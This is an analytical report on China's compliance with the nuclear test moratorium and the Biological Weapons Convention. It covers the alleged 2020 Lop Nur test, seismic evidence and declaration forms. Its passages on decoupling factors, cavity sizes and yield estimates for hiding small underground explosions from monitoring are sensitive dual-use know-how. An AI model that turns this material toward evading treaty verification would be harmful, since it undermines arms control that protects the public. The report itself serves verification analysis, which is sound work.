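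China gives up more than the United States by not testing. Weapons designers now work mainly with computer simulations, which they check against measurements from past explosions. China has tested much less, so it has far fewer of these measurements, and SWP adds that it made them with comparatively crude instruments. Chinese designers would therefore learn more from a new test than American designers would, especially while China is developing new warheads. Because keeping the moratorium is a real sacrifice for China, it is a fair measure of whether China keeps its word.

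China continued testing while it negotiated the CTBT in Geneva between 1994 and 1996. It wanted the treaty to allow "peaceful nuclear explosions", such as blasts to dig canals or release underground gas. Other governments objected that any such blast would also yield data useful for weapons. China dropped this demand in June 1996 in return for a clause that lets a later review conference allow peaceful explosions, but only by consensus.

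China's other demand was that on-site inspections be hard to start. It wanted to bar states from using national intelligence as grounds for a request, and to require a large majority of the treaty's 51-member Executive Council to approve each inspection. The United States preferred inspections to go ahead unless a majority voted to stop them. The final text allows a state to cite evidence from its own satellites and sensors, which China had opposed. But it also requires 30 of the 51 members to approve an inspection, which gave China most of what it wanted on voting.

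In October 1999 the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, partly because senators doubted that anyone could verify it in China and Russia. China's government sent the treaty to its legislature, which has never voted on it. Most outside analysts think China is waiting for the United States to ratify first. US ratification alone wouldn't bring the treaty into force, because Egypt, Iran and Israel have also signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. China could therefore ratify now without admitting inspectors, so fear of inspection alone is unlikely to explain its delay.

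### What counts as a nuclear test

The CTBT bans "any nuclear explosion" but does not define one. The United States applies the zero-yield standard, under which the treaty bans any self-sustaining, supercritical nuclear explosion, however small. It adopted this standard in August 1995, after considering an exception for very small tests.

When a plutonium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The plutonium is supercritical if each split causes more than one further split on average, so that the reaction grows, and subcritical if each causes fewer than one, so that the reaction dies out. Splitting about 57 grams of plutonium releases as much energy as a kiloton (1,000 tons) of TNT, so a nuclear explosion equivalent to five tons of TNT would split about 0.3 grams.

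In a subcritical experiment, scientists use chemical explosives to shock a small piece of plutonium without starting a growing chain reaction. The treaty allows these experiments. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) explains that American laboratories compare the results with data from tests before 1992. SWP counts 34 such American experiments since the US moratorium began. It estimates that one released nuclear energy equivalent to about 0.1 milligrams of TNT, which is 100 billion times smaller than a ten-ton explosion.

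The treaty has no agreed technical definition of where an experiment becomes a test, according to Rodgers and Bermudez in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) analysis. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, writes that the negotiating states all shared the American understanding. Both can be right, because governments can share a principle without agreeing how to measure it. The missing definition matters for experiments that release a few grams or kilograms of TNT equivalent, but not for the alleged test of June 2020, since every published estimate of its yield is at least several tons.

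Beijing denies conducting smaller nuclear tests. It has not argued that its moratorium covered only full-scale tests, although the loose wording would have allowed that argument. It took the same approach with the M-11 missiles.

### What monitoring can detect without the treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization in Vienna already runs the treaty's monitoring network. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, infrasound stations record very low sound in the air, and radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles and gases. The network's designers wanted it to detect one-kiloton underground explosions anywhere. Robert Floyd, the organization's head, says it can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more.

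Below that size, detection depends on where the explosion happens. National networks can be more sensitive, and analysts can compare a faint signal with recordings of earlier explosions at the same site. Liang cites two experts at the US weapons laboratory at Livermore, who wrote in 2020 that this method might reveal underground explosions of a few tons at known test sites. The method requires old recordings from stations that still operate, and a decoupled explosion could be many times larger than its signal suggests.

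Identifying the source of a seismic signal is harder than detecting the signal. An underground explosion pushes outward in every direction and mainly creates compressional waves, while an earthquake comes from rock sliding along a fault and creates stronger shear waves. Seismologists can usually tell the two apart if they have several stations around the source, but often can't if they have only one station and a weak signal.

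### From "concerns" to an accusation

In August 2019 the US compliance report recorded a judgement that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018". That phrase could include permitted subcritical experiments, and the State Department did not find a breach.

The 2020 edition said the United States could not rule out activities inconsistent with the moratorium. It covered 2019, so it cannot have been about June 2020. It cited extensive digging at Lop Nur, possible preparations to use the site all year round and chambers for containing explosions. It also accused China of often blocking data from its monitoring stations. The test-ban organisation said that data from China's five stations had been interrupted in 2018 but had been continuous since the end of August 2019. China had no legal duty to send the data, but interrupting it did little to help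 the government persuade others to trust its moratorium.

Satellite images later supported the claim that Lop Nur was busy. SWP lists new roads, power lines, explosives stores and tunnels built between 2020 and 2024, but notes similar construction at the American and Russian test sites. The San Juan Daily Star's *China quietly rebuilds secretive base for nuclear tests* reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry accused journalists of "clutching at shadows" when they asked about the work in December 2023. A country would build much the same things whether it was preparing subcritical experiments or preparing to resume testing if others did.

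DiNanno (2026) told the Conference on Disarmament on 6 February that China "has conducted nuclear explosive tests", including one on 22 June 2020, and was preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He also said that the Chinese military had hidden its testing because it "recognized these tests violate test ban commitments". Liang calls this the first direct American accusation that China broke its obligations as a CTBT signatory.

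Outsiders can check only the dated claim. Washington would need access to Chinese officers' communications, or a source among them, to know that they recognised a breach, and it has published no evidence of either. According to UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban*, the Washington Post reported in March that US intelligence agencies believed China had conducted a series of very small tests in recent years. Washington has given no dates for the other alleged tests.

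### What the instruments recorded

On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, gave the time of the alleged explosion as 09:18 Greenwich Mean Time and its magnitude as 2.75. The Makanchi station in eastern Kazakhstan, about 720 km from Lop Nur, recorded the signal. Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion" (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

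On 6 February Floyd's organisation said its network had not detected any event on 22 June 2020 with the characteristics of a nuclear test. On 17 February Floyd said the network had recorded "two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart", that both were far below 500 tons, and that the data alone could not establish their cause. The statements are consistent, because the network had recorded something but not a signal that the organisation could identify as a nuclear test. The first statement doesn't rule out a Chinese test, because a successfully decoupled test would have produced the same result.

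NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, detected a small signal from the Lop Nur region at the same time. The signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, which is typical of an explosion. But NORSAR warned that an earthquake can look similar at a single station. It could not locate the source precisely and concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

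In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026), the seismologist Ivan Kitov searched three days of the network's data for events that routine processing had missed. He looked in the noise for shapes similar to the recorded waveforms of 76 known events in and around the region. The search covered roughly 780 by 750 km and produced 30 candidates, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00 GMT, mostly in places with a history of such events, so Kitov attributed the majority to mines and other industry.

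Kitov did not identify a test at Lop Nur. He had only the date from news reports and did not know that Washington would point to 09:18 GMT. His result is weak evidence against a test. The method works best when a known event lies close to the one sought, and it requires matching signals at enough stations. Kitov took his known events from a catalogue that began after China's last known test, so they included no known Chinese test. The study is more useful for showing how common small blasts are in the region during working hours, and 09:18 GMT was mid-afternoon in Xinjiang.

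The network catalogued only one event in the area that day, at 10:38 GMT, with a magnitude of 3.87. Kitov considers it too strong to confuse with the alleged test. It is almost certainly the event that Rodgers and Bermudez found in US Geological Survey records at magnitude 4.1, about 200 km from the test site.

Rodgers and Bermudez also compared satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020, the second taken three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant change. The images would probably have shown a new crater or a rush of vehicles, but a small explosion deep in a tunnel might not disturb the surface. China may also have used another part of the site, and workers could have finished digging a cavity before March.

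#### The second signal

The two signals twelve seconds apart have become part of the case against China. SWP interprets the second as a cavity collapsing after the explosion, which would fit a decoupled test. But decoupling works best when the cavity walls hold, and in this case they would have failed within seconds. Seismologists recorded a collapse about eight minutes after North Korea's September 2017 test. Two quarry blasts, or a small earthquake and an aftershock, could also produce signals twelve seconds apart. Yeaw himself spoke of "a singular explosion".

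A collapse pulls the surrounding ground inward, while an explosion pushes it outward, so good recordings from several directions could distinguish them. Nobody has published such recordings for this event.

### How large the explosion could have been

Seismologists estimate an underground explosion's yield from its magnitude. A standard relation for hard rock is:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log10(yield in kilotons)

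Subtracting 4.45 from the magnitude of 2.75 and dividing by 0.75 gives about −2.27, and 10 to the power of −2.27 is about 0.0054. The yield is therefore about 0.0054 kilotons, or 5 tons, if the explosion was fully coupled, meaning that the explosive was packed tightly against the rock. Weitz's *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations* also gives about 5 tons.

Setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity can make it appear smaller in seismic measurements. An explosion packed into rock crushes and melts the rock around it, and the shock travels outward as strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, the hot gas expands before it reaches the walls, so it puts less pressure on them. If the pressure is low enough, the rock springs back without breaking and much less energy leaves as seismic waves. The decoupling factor measures how much smaller the explosion appears.

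The largest decoupling factor on record is 70, from a test in a salt dome, according to a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences that Liang summarises. The academies expected a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock. Kitov cites chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities that achieved factors of only 5 to 10.

| Where the explosion took place | Decoupling factor | Yield from the standard relation | Yield if the slope is 1 instead of 0.75 |
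|---|---|---|---|
| Packed into hard rock | 1 | about 5 tons | about 20 tons |
| Tunnel-like cavity | 5 to 10 | about 27 to 54 tons | about 100 to 200 tons |
| Large round cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 | about 110 to 220 tons | about 400 to 800 tons |
| Large cavity in salt | 70 | about 380 tons | about 1,400 tons |

The table includes the last column because the standard relation may not hold for such a small event. Seismologists fitted it mainly to Soviet tests above a kiloton, and theory suggests that magnitude falls faster with yield in smaller explosions. The relation also uses a magnitude measured from distant compressional waves, while the 2.75 figure comes from a single nearer station and may be on a different scale. An error of a quarter of a magnitude unit would roughly double or halve the estimated yield.

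The relation passes one rough check. It gives a magnitude of about 4.2 for a 500-ton explosion, which is close to 4.0, the approximate magnitude above which Kitov estimates the network's catalogue for this region is complete. The waves from the June 2020 event would have been about 30 times smaller than those from a 500-ton explosion, which explains why the network could record the event but not identify it.

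Estimates also differ because seismologists often define the decoupling factor by the height of the waves, while the table applies it directly to the yield. Using wave height and the standard relation, factors of 20 to 40 would imply about 290 to 740 tons. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, told Brumfiel that the signal would correspond to perhaps tens of tons without decoupling and hundreds of tons or even a kiloton with it. SWP starts from 10 tons, a figure it attributes to the State Department, and arrives at 200 to 400 tons.

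It is also unclear whether China had suitable salt to test in. Its known underground tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other hard rock. Rodgers and Bermudez describe the site as suited to decoupling because it lies in a salt lake, but salt deposits on a dry lake bed are not the same as the thick underground salt that gave the factor of 70. The hard-rock figures are the better guide unless someone shows that China dug into deep salt.

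#### The cavity China would have needed

Kitov estimates that a cavity with a radius of about 20 metres could hide a one-kiloton explosion. The volume needed rises in proportion to the yield if the depth and rock stay the same. An explosion of 110 to 220 tons would therefore need a cavity with a radius of about 10 to 12 metres, which would mean removing roughly 3,700 to 7,400 cubic metres of rock.

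China could dig such a chamber, and the tunnelling at Lop Nur would help hide the rubble. China would also have to stop radioactive gas from escaping through cracks, which Kitov considers a serious problem in hard rock. No one has published evidence of a radioactive trace, which counts slightly against a nuclear test, though a small explosion deep underground may leak very little.

### What China could have learned

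The possible military value depends on which row of the table is right. According to Liang, the National Academies judged that explosions under 100 tons could help with safety tests and simple low-yield fission weapons. Tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help designers improve implosion weapons, which squeeze the nuclear material until it explodes, and prove that compact warheads work. An experiment barely above the supercritical threshold would be useful mainly for studying safety and checking some computer models.

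Tong Zhao, the Carnegie Endowment specialist on China's nuclear forces, told Brumfiel that China might want low-yield weapons for a limited war with the United States or new designs for hypersonic missiles. American estimates that China is seeking a warhead of under 10 kilotons fit the first motive, but they don't show that it tested one in 2020.

An accident is also possible. In a safety test, engineers detonate one part of a warhead's chemical explosive to check that a fire or crash would not cause a nuclear explosion. SWP considers 200 to 400 tons unusually high for such a test, but Rodgers and Bermudez cite an American safety test in December 1957 that unexpectedly produced 500 tons. If something similar happened in a containment chamber at Lop Nur, China would have broken the zero-yield standard without planning to, and would have had a strong reason not to disclose it.

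### How strong the case is

SWP's August study is the most detailed public argument that China probably tested. It argues that a blast of 200 to 400 tons was probably nuclear because chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. But the signal alone does not show an explosion that large. SWP gets the figure by assuming that China decoupled the blast, which is part of what it needs to prove.

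Without decoupling, 5 to 20 tons of ordinary explosive would be enough to produce the seismic signal. American scientists set off 16.3 metric tons in a chamber at the Nevada test site in October 2023, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. China could legally have done something similar or blasted rock for the tunnels it was digging.

SWP calls the evidence inconclusive but argues that, if Beijing fails to respond openly, there would be strong grounds to conclude that the event was a secret test. That puts too much weight on silence. China refuses to publish even the number of its warheads, so its refusal to explain a blast at a secret military site is weak evidence of what caused it. Still, if the cause were routine construction, Beijing could easily have said so, and it has not.

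US agencies may have better evidence, such as intercepted messages or signals from closer sensors. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that American experiments with buried chemical explosives between 2021 and 2023 may have helped analysts reinterpret data from 2020. This is a guess, but it would provide a non-political explanation for why Washington became more certain years after the event.

On the published data, a secret Chinese test is a serious possibility, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies has good grounds to treat it as established. The episode resembles the kind of breach the verification view predicts, one that is militarily useful but leaves only ambiguous traces. That resemblance is not evidence of cheating, because an innocent explosion would also leave ambiguous traces.

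### China's denial and the charge of a pretext

Lin Jian, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, called the accusation "completely groundless" on 11 February and said Washington was inventing pretexts to resume its own tests. He urged the United States to renew the five nuclear powers' commitment to a moratorium. He did not discuss the signal or say what was happening at Lop Nur on the day it was recorded.

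Some evidence supports the charge that the accusation is a pretext for the United States to resume testing. On 30 October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno cited that announcement just before he accused China. According to SWP, the American moratorium also has a clause that would let the United States resume testing if another state tests. The accusation could therefore have legal as well as political uses.

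But the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon explained that the planned American tests would be subcritical. SWP and the CSIS analysts both take the accusation seriously but oppose a return to testing, because China would learn more from a new round than the United States would. Washington may have a motive to exaggerate, but that is not evidence of what happened underground in 2020.

### Talks, visits and a tunnel in Nevada

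In September 2026, as Xi Jinping visited the White House, the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States and China had been confidentially discussing suspected Chinese nuclear tests. Lenta.ru's *В США рассказали о давлении на Китай по важному вопросу* (2026), a Russian summary of the report, says the talks took place alongside multilateral meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca. American officials wanted China to respond to information about the suspected tests, give notice of ballistic missile launches and be more open about how many weapons it has. More talks were due in October.

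On 6 October CNN reported that the two sides had also discussed visiting each other's nuclear facilities. Atwood and Winkie describe the Trump administration as pushing for the visits, while CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) relays CNN's report that China first raised the idea earlier in the year; both could be true. *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), from the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网), adds that the discussions covered test sites but remained preliminary and informal, and that Reuters could not verify the report.

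If China did propose the visits, its position has changed. The Biden administration had invited observers from the other four recognised nuclear powers to the Nevada test site, and SWP reports that China and Russia declined. The proposal would also be evidence against the prediction, drawn from the self-restraint view, that China will refuse inspections outside a treaty. But the host of a visit decides what guests see. In March 2026 China took diplomats from nearly 20 countries to its retired "816" nuclear plant in Chongqing, where they could learn nothing about current work at Lop Nur.

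On 30 September, the United States detonated chemical explosives and released radioactive tracers in P Tunnel at the Nevada test site. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reports that the aim was to improve detection of decoupled explosions of the kind Washington attributes to China. The experiment appears to be part of the same series as the 16.3-ton blast of 2023. In that series, scientists vary the size and shape of the chamber and compare the signals.

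Such measurements could narrow the range of yields for a given signal, although Nevada's rock may behave differently from Lop Nur's. They would be most useful for a future event, when analysts could also look for gases and other traces while they were fresh. For June 2020, analysts have only what sensors recorded at the time.

### What inspectors could still find

More than six years after the event, inspectors would be too late to find some of the best evidence. They would normally look for argon-37, a radioactive gas that forms when neutrons from an explosion strike calcium in the rock. Half of it decays every 35 days, so after 67 such periods essentially none would remain. Any aftershocks would also have stopped long ago.

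About 86% of the caesium-137 from a nuclear explosion in June 2020 would remain, but China's earlier underground tests also left caesium at Lop Nur. Ruthenium-106 would be more useful because half of it decays in about a year. Roughly 1% of the amount from June 2020 would remain, compared with about a billionth of the amount from July 1996. If inspectors drilled into the right cavity and found measurable ruthenium-106 in the debris, they would have very strong evidence of a recent nuclear explosion. Plutonium without such fission products would point towards a subcritical experiment.

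The hardest part of an inspection would be finding the right cavity. A CTBT inspection may cover up to 1,000 square kilometres, and the Lop Nur base is roughly a hundred times that size, about as large as Virginia. Known tunnels would narrow the search, but the published seismic data do not locate the event well. China could also have filled the cavity or let it collapse.

Finding evidence of a test would therefore settle the dispute, but finding none would settle it only if inspectors chose the tunnels, took their own samples and had China's records of where it dug. A short tour of sites that Chinese officials chose would reveal very little about what happened in 2020. A visit could help more with detecting future tests if both sides left seismic sensors and gas samplers near each other's test tunnels. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association has proposed technical talks on voluntary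 measures to detect and deter very small tests, according to the association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. China and the United States could agree to such measures before the treaty enters into force.

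## Whether China's declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention are complete

Every year China reports to the other BWC members on its laboratories and defence research, which many members fail to do. The United States says these reports leave out an offensive weapons programme that lasted until at least the late 1980s, and recent toxin research at military institutions. China says it has never had biological weapons. Outsiders have even less evidence than in the nuclear testing dispute, because no network of sensors could have recorded the work and China does not appear to have published any of its reports.

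### What China took on

China acceded to the convention on 15 November 1984. Article I bans biological weapons, and Article II required China to destroy any it had or divert them to peaceful purposes. The original members had nine months to do this, but the BWC Review Conference agreed that later members should have finished by the time they joined. Any Chinese weapons programme should therefore have ended by the day China acceded, though running one before then would not have broken the convention.

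Members agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly reports, first did so in 1987 and expanded the reports in 1991. UNODA's *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015), a manual from the UN's disarmament office, calls participation a requirement for every member, because the 1986 conference decided that members "are to implement" the measures. The U.S. State Department calls participation a politically binding commitment. On this reading, a country that leaves something out of its report breaks a political commitment, but it breaks the treaty only if what it left out was itself illegal.

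*The Biological Weapons Convention* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists the main contents of China's reports. The table compares that list with the current forms.

| Form | What members report | On China's published list? |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories with the highest level of containment | Yes |
| A, part 2 | Biological defence research programmes | Yes |
| B | Outbreaks of infectious disease | Yes |
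| C | Publication of biological research | Yes |
| E | Laws and regulations | Yes |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes | No |
| G | Vaccine production facilities | Yes |

The ministry's list ends with "etc.", so China may file Form F as well. On that form, a country states separately whether it has had an offensive programme and a defensive one since the start of 1946, gives the dates and summarises the work. For an offensive programme, the summary should cover production, testing, stockpiling and destruction. The country decides how much detail to give. If it has had neither kind of programme, it ticks a box marked "nothing to declare".

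A Form F can be incomplete without being dishonest. Britain declared in 1992 that it had run an offensive programme from 1940 until the late 1950s. Twenty years later it added some wartime experiments on livestock diseases, because officials reviewing old files had found records of them. South Africa's omission is harder to excuse. It did not declare Project Coast, its chemical and biological warfare programme of 1981 to 1995, although its truth commission had examined the programme in the late 1990s. *Biological Weapons Convention* (2014), a paper from the African research institute ISS, questioned whether Form F builds confidence when such an omission goes unacknowledged.

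China's ministry says the country has filed reports every year since 1989, and the US State Department agrees, though another page from the same ministry gives the first year as 1988. Just over 110 of the 186 members filed in 2024, so China's filing record is better than average. Each country chooses whether to publish its reports, and most do not. Members filed 104 reports in 2023 and made 31 of them public.

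Governments can see more of the reports than the public can. According to UNODA's *Confidence Building Measures*, every BWC member has access to all the reports filed since 1987. If the United States misdescribed what China had filed, nearly 190 other governments could find out. The American account of what China's reports omit is therefore fairly credible, but it does not establish whether China had anything more to declare.

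### The programme China says it never had

NTI's *China Biological Overview* traces China's attitude to biological weapons to the Japanese occupation of 1937 to 1945, when Japan used them against Chinese people on a large scale. That experience could have led Chinese leaders to reject such weapons or to want their own.

The State Department assesses that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. It reports that China turned several diseases and toxins into weapons and probably produced them at two facilities, one in Beijing and one in Lingbao, in central China. The department says China has never identified either facility in its yearly reports.

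The accusation against China depends largely on dates. The department's 2025 report places production at the two sites "prior to China signing the BWC in 1972". That date is wrong, since the convention opened for signature in 1972 and China joined in 1984. If both plants closed before November 1984, running them was legal under the BWC, and China's only fault would be leaving them off Form F. The more serious charge is that the programme continued after China joined. The Washington Times (2022) reported that year's American finding as offensive work "until 1987", which would mean about three years of illegal activity.

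In the editions from 2023 to 2025, the department did not conclude from this that China had violated the convention. It says it lacks the information to determine whether China eliminated the programme, as Article II requires. It says Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes now and are violating the convention, but makes no such claim about China's present activities.

The alleged past programme is plausible even without the intelligence behind the allegation. The other four recognised nuclear powers all had offensive biological weapons programmes at some point after 1945, and one of them, the Soviet Union, was China's main enemy for much of the period. The State Department has raised questions about China since its 1993 report, under presidents of both parties. However, nobody has published a Chinese document, a sample or a first-hand account from inside the programme. American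 intelligence agencies also wrongly judged in October 2002 that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme, and investigators found none after the invasion.

When China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it declared former chemical weapons production facilities, and inspectors could check that declaration. It has declared no past offensive programme under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. China may have had a chemical programme and no biological one, in which case both declarations were true, or it may be more candid when it expects inspections.

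If the American dates are right, China also had a strong reason to keep quiet. By the time members introduced Form F, answering accurately would have meant admitting that China had broken the treaty for several years. President Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet programme in 1992, but Washington has called Russia's later declarations incomplete and misleading ever since. Chinese officials might therefore expect an admission to start a dispute about what else China had not admitted.

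China's denial also makes it impossible to settle whether it met its Article II obligation to destroy any biological weapons it had or convert them to peaceful use. The State Department says it has no information showing that China did either. China could provide that information only by admitting that it once had such weapons, and if it never had any, the information doesn't exist.

### How the American wording changed

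What the State Department says publicly about China has varied with the format of its reports as well as with its evidence. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019), the 2018 edition covered only Russia under the BWC, and the 2019 edition included profiles of other countries. The table gives the main wording since then on China's recent research. "BW" means biological weapons or biological warfare.

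| Edition | How the department described the research | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Activities with "potential" dual-use applications | |
| 2021 | "activities with dual-use applications" | No "potential" |
| 2022 | Continued activities with "dual-use applications" | Names two facilities from the alleged past programme |
| 2023 | Continued activities "with potential BW applications" | "Potential" returns, but now before weapons; marine toxins appear in the supporting text |
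| 2024 | The same, "including possible development of toxins for military purposes" | Toxins enter the formal finding |
| 2025 | "previously engaged" in such activities, including "research of toxins for potential military purposes" | "Research" replaces "development"; a sentence on artificial intelligence |

The absence of the word "potential" in 2021 mattered less than The Washington Times supposed. The newspaper paraphrased the research as having "military applications", but the department's phrase, quoted in a bill in the U.S. Congress, was "dual-use applications". "Dual-use" already implies potential, because it describes research that could serve either civilian or military ends.

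The 2023 wording was arguably a bigger step, although "potential" had come back, because the department now wrote about possible weapons applications instead of possible military uses in general. The U.S. State Department (2023) also reported that Chinese military medical institutions had studied powerful toxins, including some from marine animals, and had left this work out of China's yearly reports. A year later, the U.S. State Department (2024) moved marine toxins from the supporting text to the formal finding. The Washington Times (2024) wrote that the US government was airing its concerns about these toxins for the first time, but the department had already reported on them in 2023.

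In 2025 the department softened its language on toxins from "possible development" to "research". The difference could matter legally, because Article I bans developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring and retaining biological weapons but does not mention research, though research aimed at a weapon would at some point become development. The department also replaced "continued to engage" with the milder-sounding "previously engaged". This probably does not mean that the work had stopped, because the same edition says that Chinese military medical institutions did research of concern in 2024, the year under review.

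The department also named the two facilities in 2022, left them out in 2023 and 2024, and restored them in 2025 without explaining why. Year-to-year edits are weak evidence of anything happening in Chinese laboratories, and anyone who reads each one as a message from the intelligence agencies would have to explain these reversals too. Every edition from 2021 to 2025 puts China's recent research in the same category, expressing a compliance concern without finding a violation.

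The department does not appear to have published a 2026 edition, so the April 2025 text is its latest public assessment.

#### The sentence about artificial intelligence

The Washington Times (2025) reported that China's military "is using artificial intelligence" in its biological and toxin research, and attributed this to the 2025 compliance report. In that report, the department judged only that China "probably is capable of using publicly available" AI tools to advance efforts related to weapons applications. It did not mention the military in that sentence, name a project or say that anyone in China had used AI this way.

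Most countries with a good university biology program could be called capable of using public software. In the preceding sentence, the department judged that China probably cannot make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation, so the two sentences look like a short survey of Chinese capabilities rather than a report of something American agencies observed. Officials may know more than they published, but in the public text Washington does not accuse China of using AI to develop biological weapons.

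### Why the research is hard to judge

To protect its soldiers from a disease, a country has to study how the disease spreads, what dose makes people ill and how to treat them. It would start with much the same questions if it wanted to use the disease as a weapon. British officials who began their programme in 1940 assumed that they could defend against biological attack only after fully examining how to carry one out. Britain later ran trials at sea while it still had an offensive programme, and told other BWC members that the results were relevant to defence.

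The United States has faced suspicion for similar reasons. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a small production plant and a copy of a Soviet biological bomb to study the threat from other countries. The US government called the projects defensive, but it had not listed them in its yearly BWC reports. If a foreign government had discovered the projects first, it could easily have taken them for a weapons programme.

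The State Department separates the two by looking for intent. It defines a biological warfare programme as an effort, approved by a country's leadership, to acquire agents for use or potential use as weapons. Large-scale production, delivery devices and military plans for using an agent would all be strong evidence. The department publishes no evidence that China has any of these today. It describes research at military institutions that it says raises concern, but readers cannot tell whether officials have seen Chinese military orders or only journal articles.

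Whether the alleged omission of marine toxin research is a real one also depends partly on how China reads the forms. On part 1 of Form A, a country with top-containment laboratories has to report only those, and toxin research doesn't normally need one. Part 2 covers defence research, which includes the study of toxins. If Chinese military doctors are looking for treatments as part of a defence programme, China should describe the work in part 2. If they are studying seafood poisoning or searching for new medicines, Chinese officials could argue that the work is ordinary medical research and belongs in neither part. That reading would be defensible but narrow for work at a military institution, and it would do little to reassure other countries.

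The toxin case counts against the idea that China's declarations are thin because nobody presses it for better ones. The United States publicly identified the omission of toxin work in April 2023, and by its account China's reports still left that work out in 2025. But a complaint in an American report is not the same as direct questioning, and the two governments have hardly discussed the matter with each other.

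#### The meetings that did not happen

American and Chinese officials planned a video meeting in 2020 to discuss Washington's concerns. According to The Washington Times, the Chinese side did not appear, citing unspecified technical problems, the first such refusal in four years. The State Department proposed a new date in early 2022, and China cancelled again. By the end of that year Beijing had still not committed to a meeting, although the two delegations discussed ways to strengthen the treaty at the BWC review conference in Geneva.

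US and Chinese officials discussed compliance during wider arms control talks in Washington in November 2023, but the US State Department did not report what China said. In July 2024 Beijing suspended the talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. It had withdrawn from other voluntary exchanges before. Unofficial contacts have been steadier. In February 2026 NTI, a US non-profit, and CACDA, a Chinese arms control association, issued a joint statement on biosecurity (NTI and CACDA, 2026).

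China's refusals are consistent with having something to hide, but their timing suggests another reason. From 2020 to 2022, American politicians blamed China for the COVID-19 pandemic and some called the virus a weapon, so Chinese officials may have expected any meeting about biology to turn into an argument about Wuhan. The State Department, however, wrote in 2023 that the virus was not developed as a biological weapon and that its origins were unrelated to China's compliance with the BWC.

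Washington also has a stronger option that it has not used. Under Article V of the convention, a member can call a formal consultative meeting to present its concerns to all the others. Cuba did this in 1997 and Russia in 2022, both times against the United States. A meeting about China would pressure Beijing to answer, but American officials would have to decide how much of their intelligence to reveal.

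### Defectors, scholars and newspapers

Some published claims go well beyond the US government's. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that China had suffered a serious accident at a secret weapons plant in the late 1980s. He had never worked in a Chinese weapons programme and was reporting what Soviet analysts had inferred from satellite images and disease outbreaks.

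Defectors can be excellent sources when they describe their own work. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, revealed a programme much larger than Western governments had suspected. Visits, other defectors and finally Yeltsin confirmed much of what he said. No comparable Chinese witness has come forward publicly. Alibek's account of China is second-hand, and no independent evidence has confirmed it.

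Shoham (2015), writing in an Indian defence journal, asserted that a broad Chinese programme "still persists", with offensive and defensive branches that often work together. The State Department, which has access to secret intelligence, has not claimed as much. Shoham could still be right, but he would need evidence that American officials lack or have chosen not to act on.

Newspaper reports are most useful when they quote an official document that readers can check, and the document often supports a weaker claim than the report makes. The Washington Times (2020) began its article on that year's compliance report by stating that China "is conducting clandestine biological weapons-related research", but the department had only expressed a concern. The newspaper's articles on marine toxins in 2024 and AI in 2025 also overstated their source. The 2025 article also cites a Chinese military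 textbook that discusses genetic attacks on particular ethnic groups. The textbook is poor evidence that anyone is building such weapons, since officers also write about weapons they fear an enemy might use.

### China's support for inspections

Beijing's main answer to doubts about its declarations is that it wants the BWC to have inspectors and Washington does not. From 1995 to 2001, BWC members negotiated a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations, visits and investigations. China took part in the detailed work, and its *Declaration formats* (1998), a nine-page working paper, dealt with the information that states should give about their biological defence programmes. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defence and commercial secrets.

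That history fits poorly with Washington's present insistence that arms control agreements must be verifiable, since the United States helped create the lack of verification it now complains about. American officials can reply that weak inspections are worse than none, because a cheating state could pass them and claim a clean record. This argument has some merit in biology, where a laboratory can remove the evidence quickly.

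In 2022 the BWC's members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) lists verification as one of seven topics on the group's agenda, along with transparency, scientific developments and technical cooperation. China submitted a paper arguing that a verification mechanism is the most effective way to ensure compliance, and called for discussions to prepare for new negotiations. Its ministry's summary of the proposal does not specify who could order an inspection or whether inspectors could enter military laboratories.

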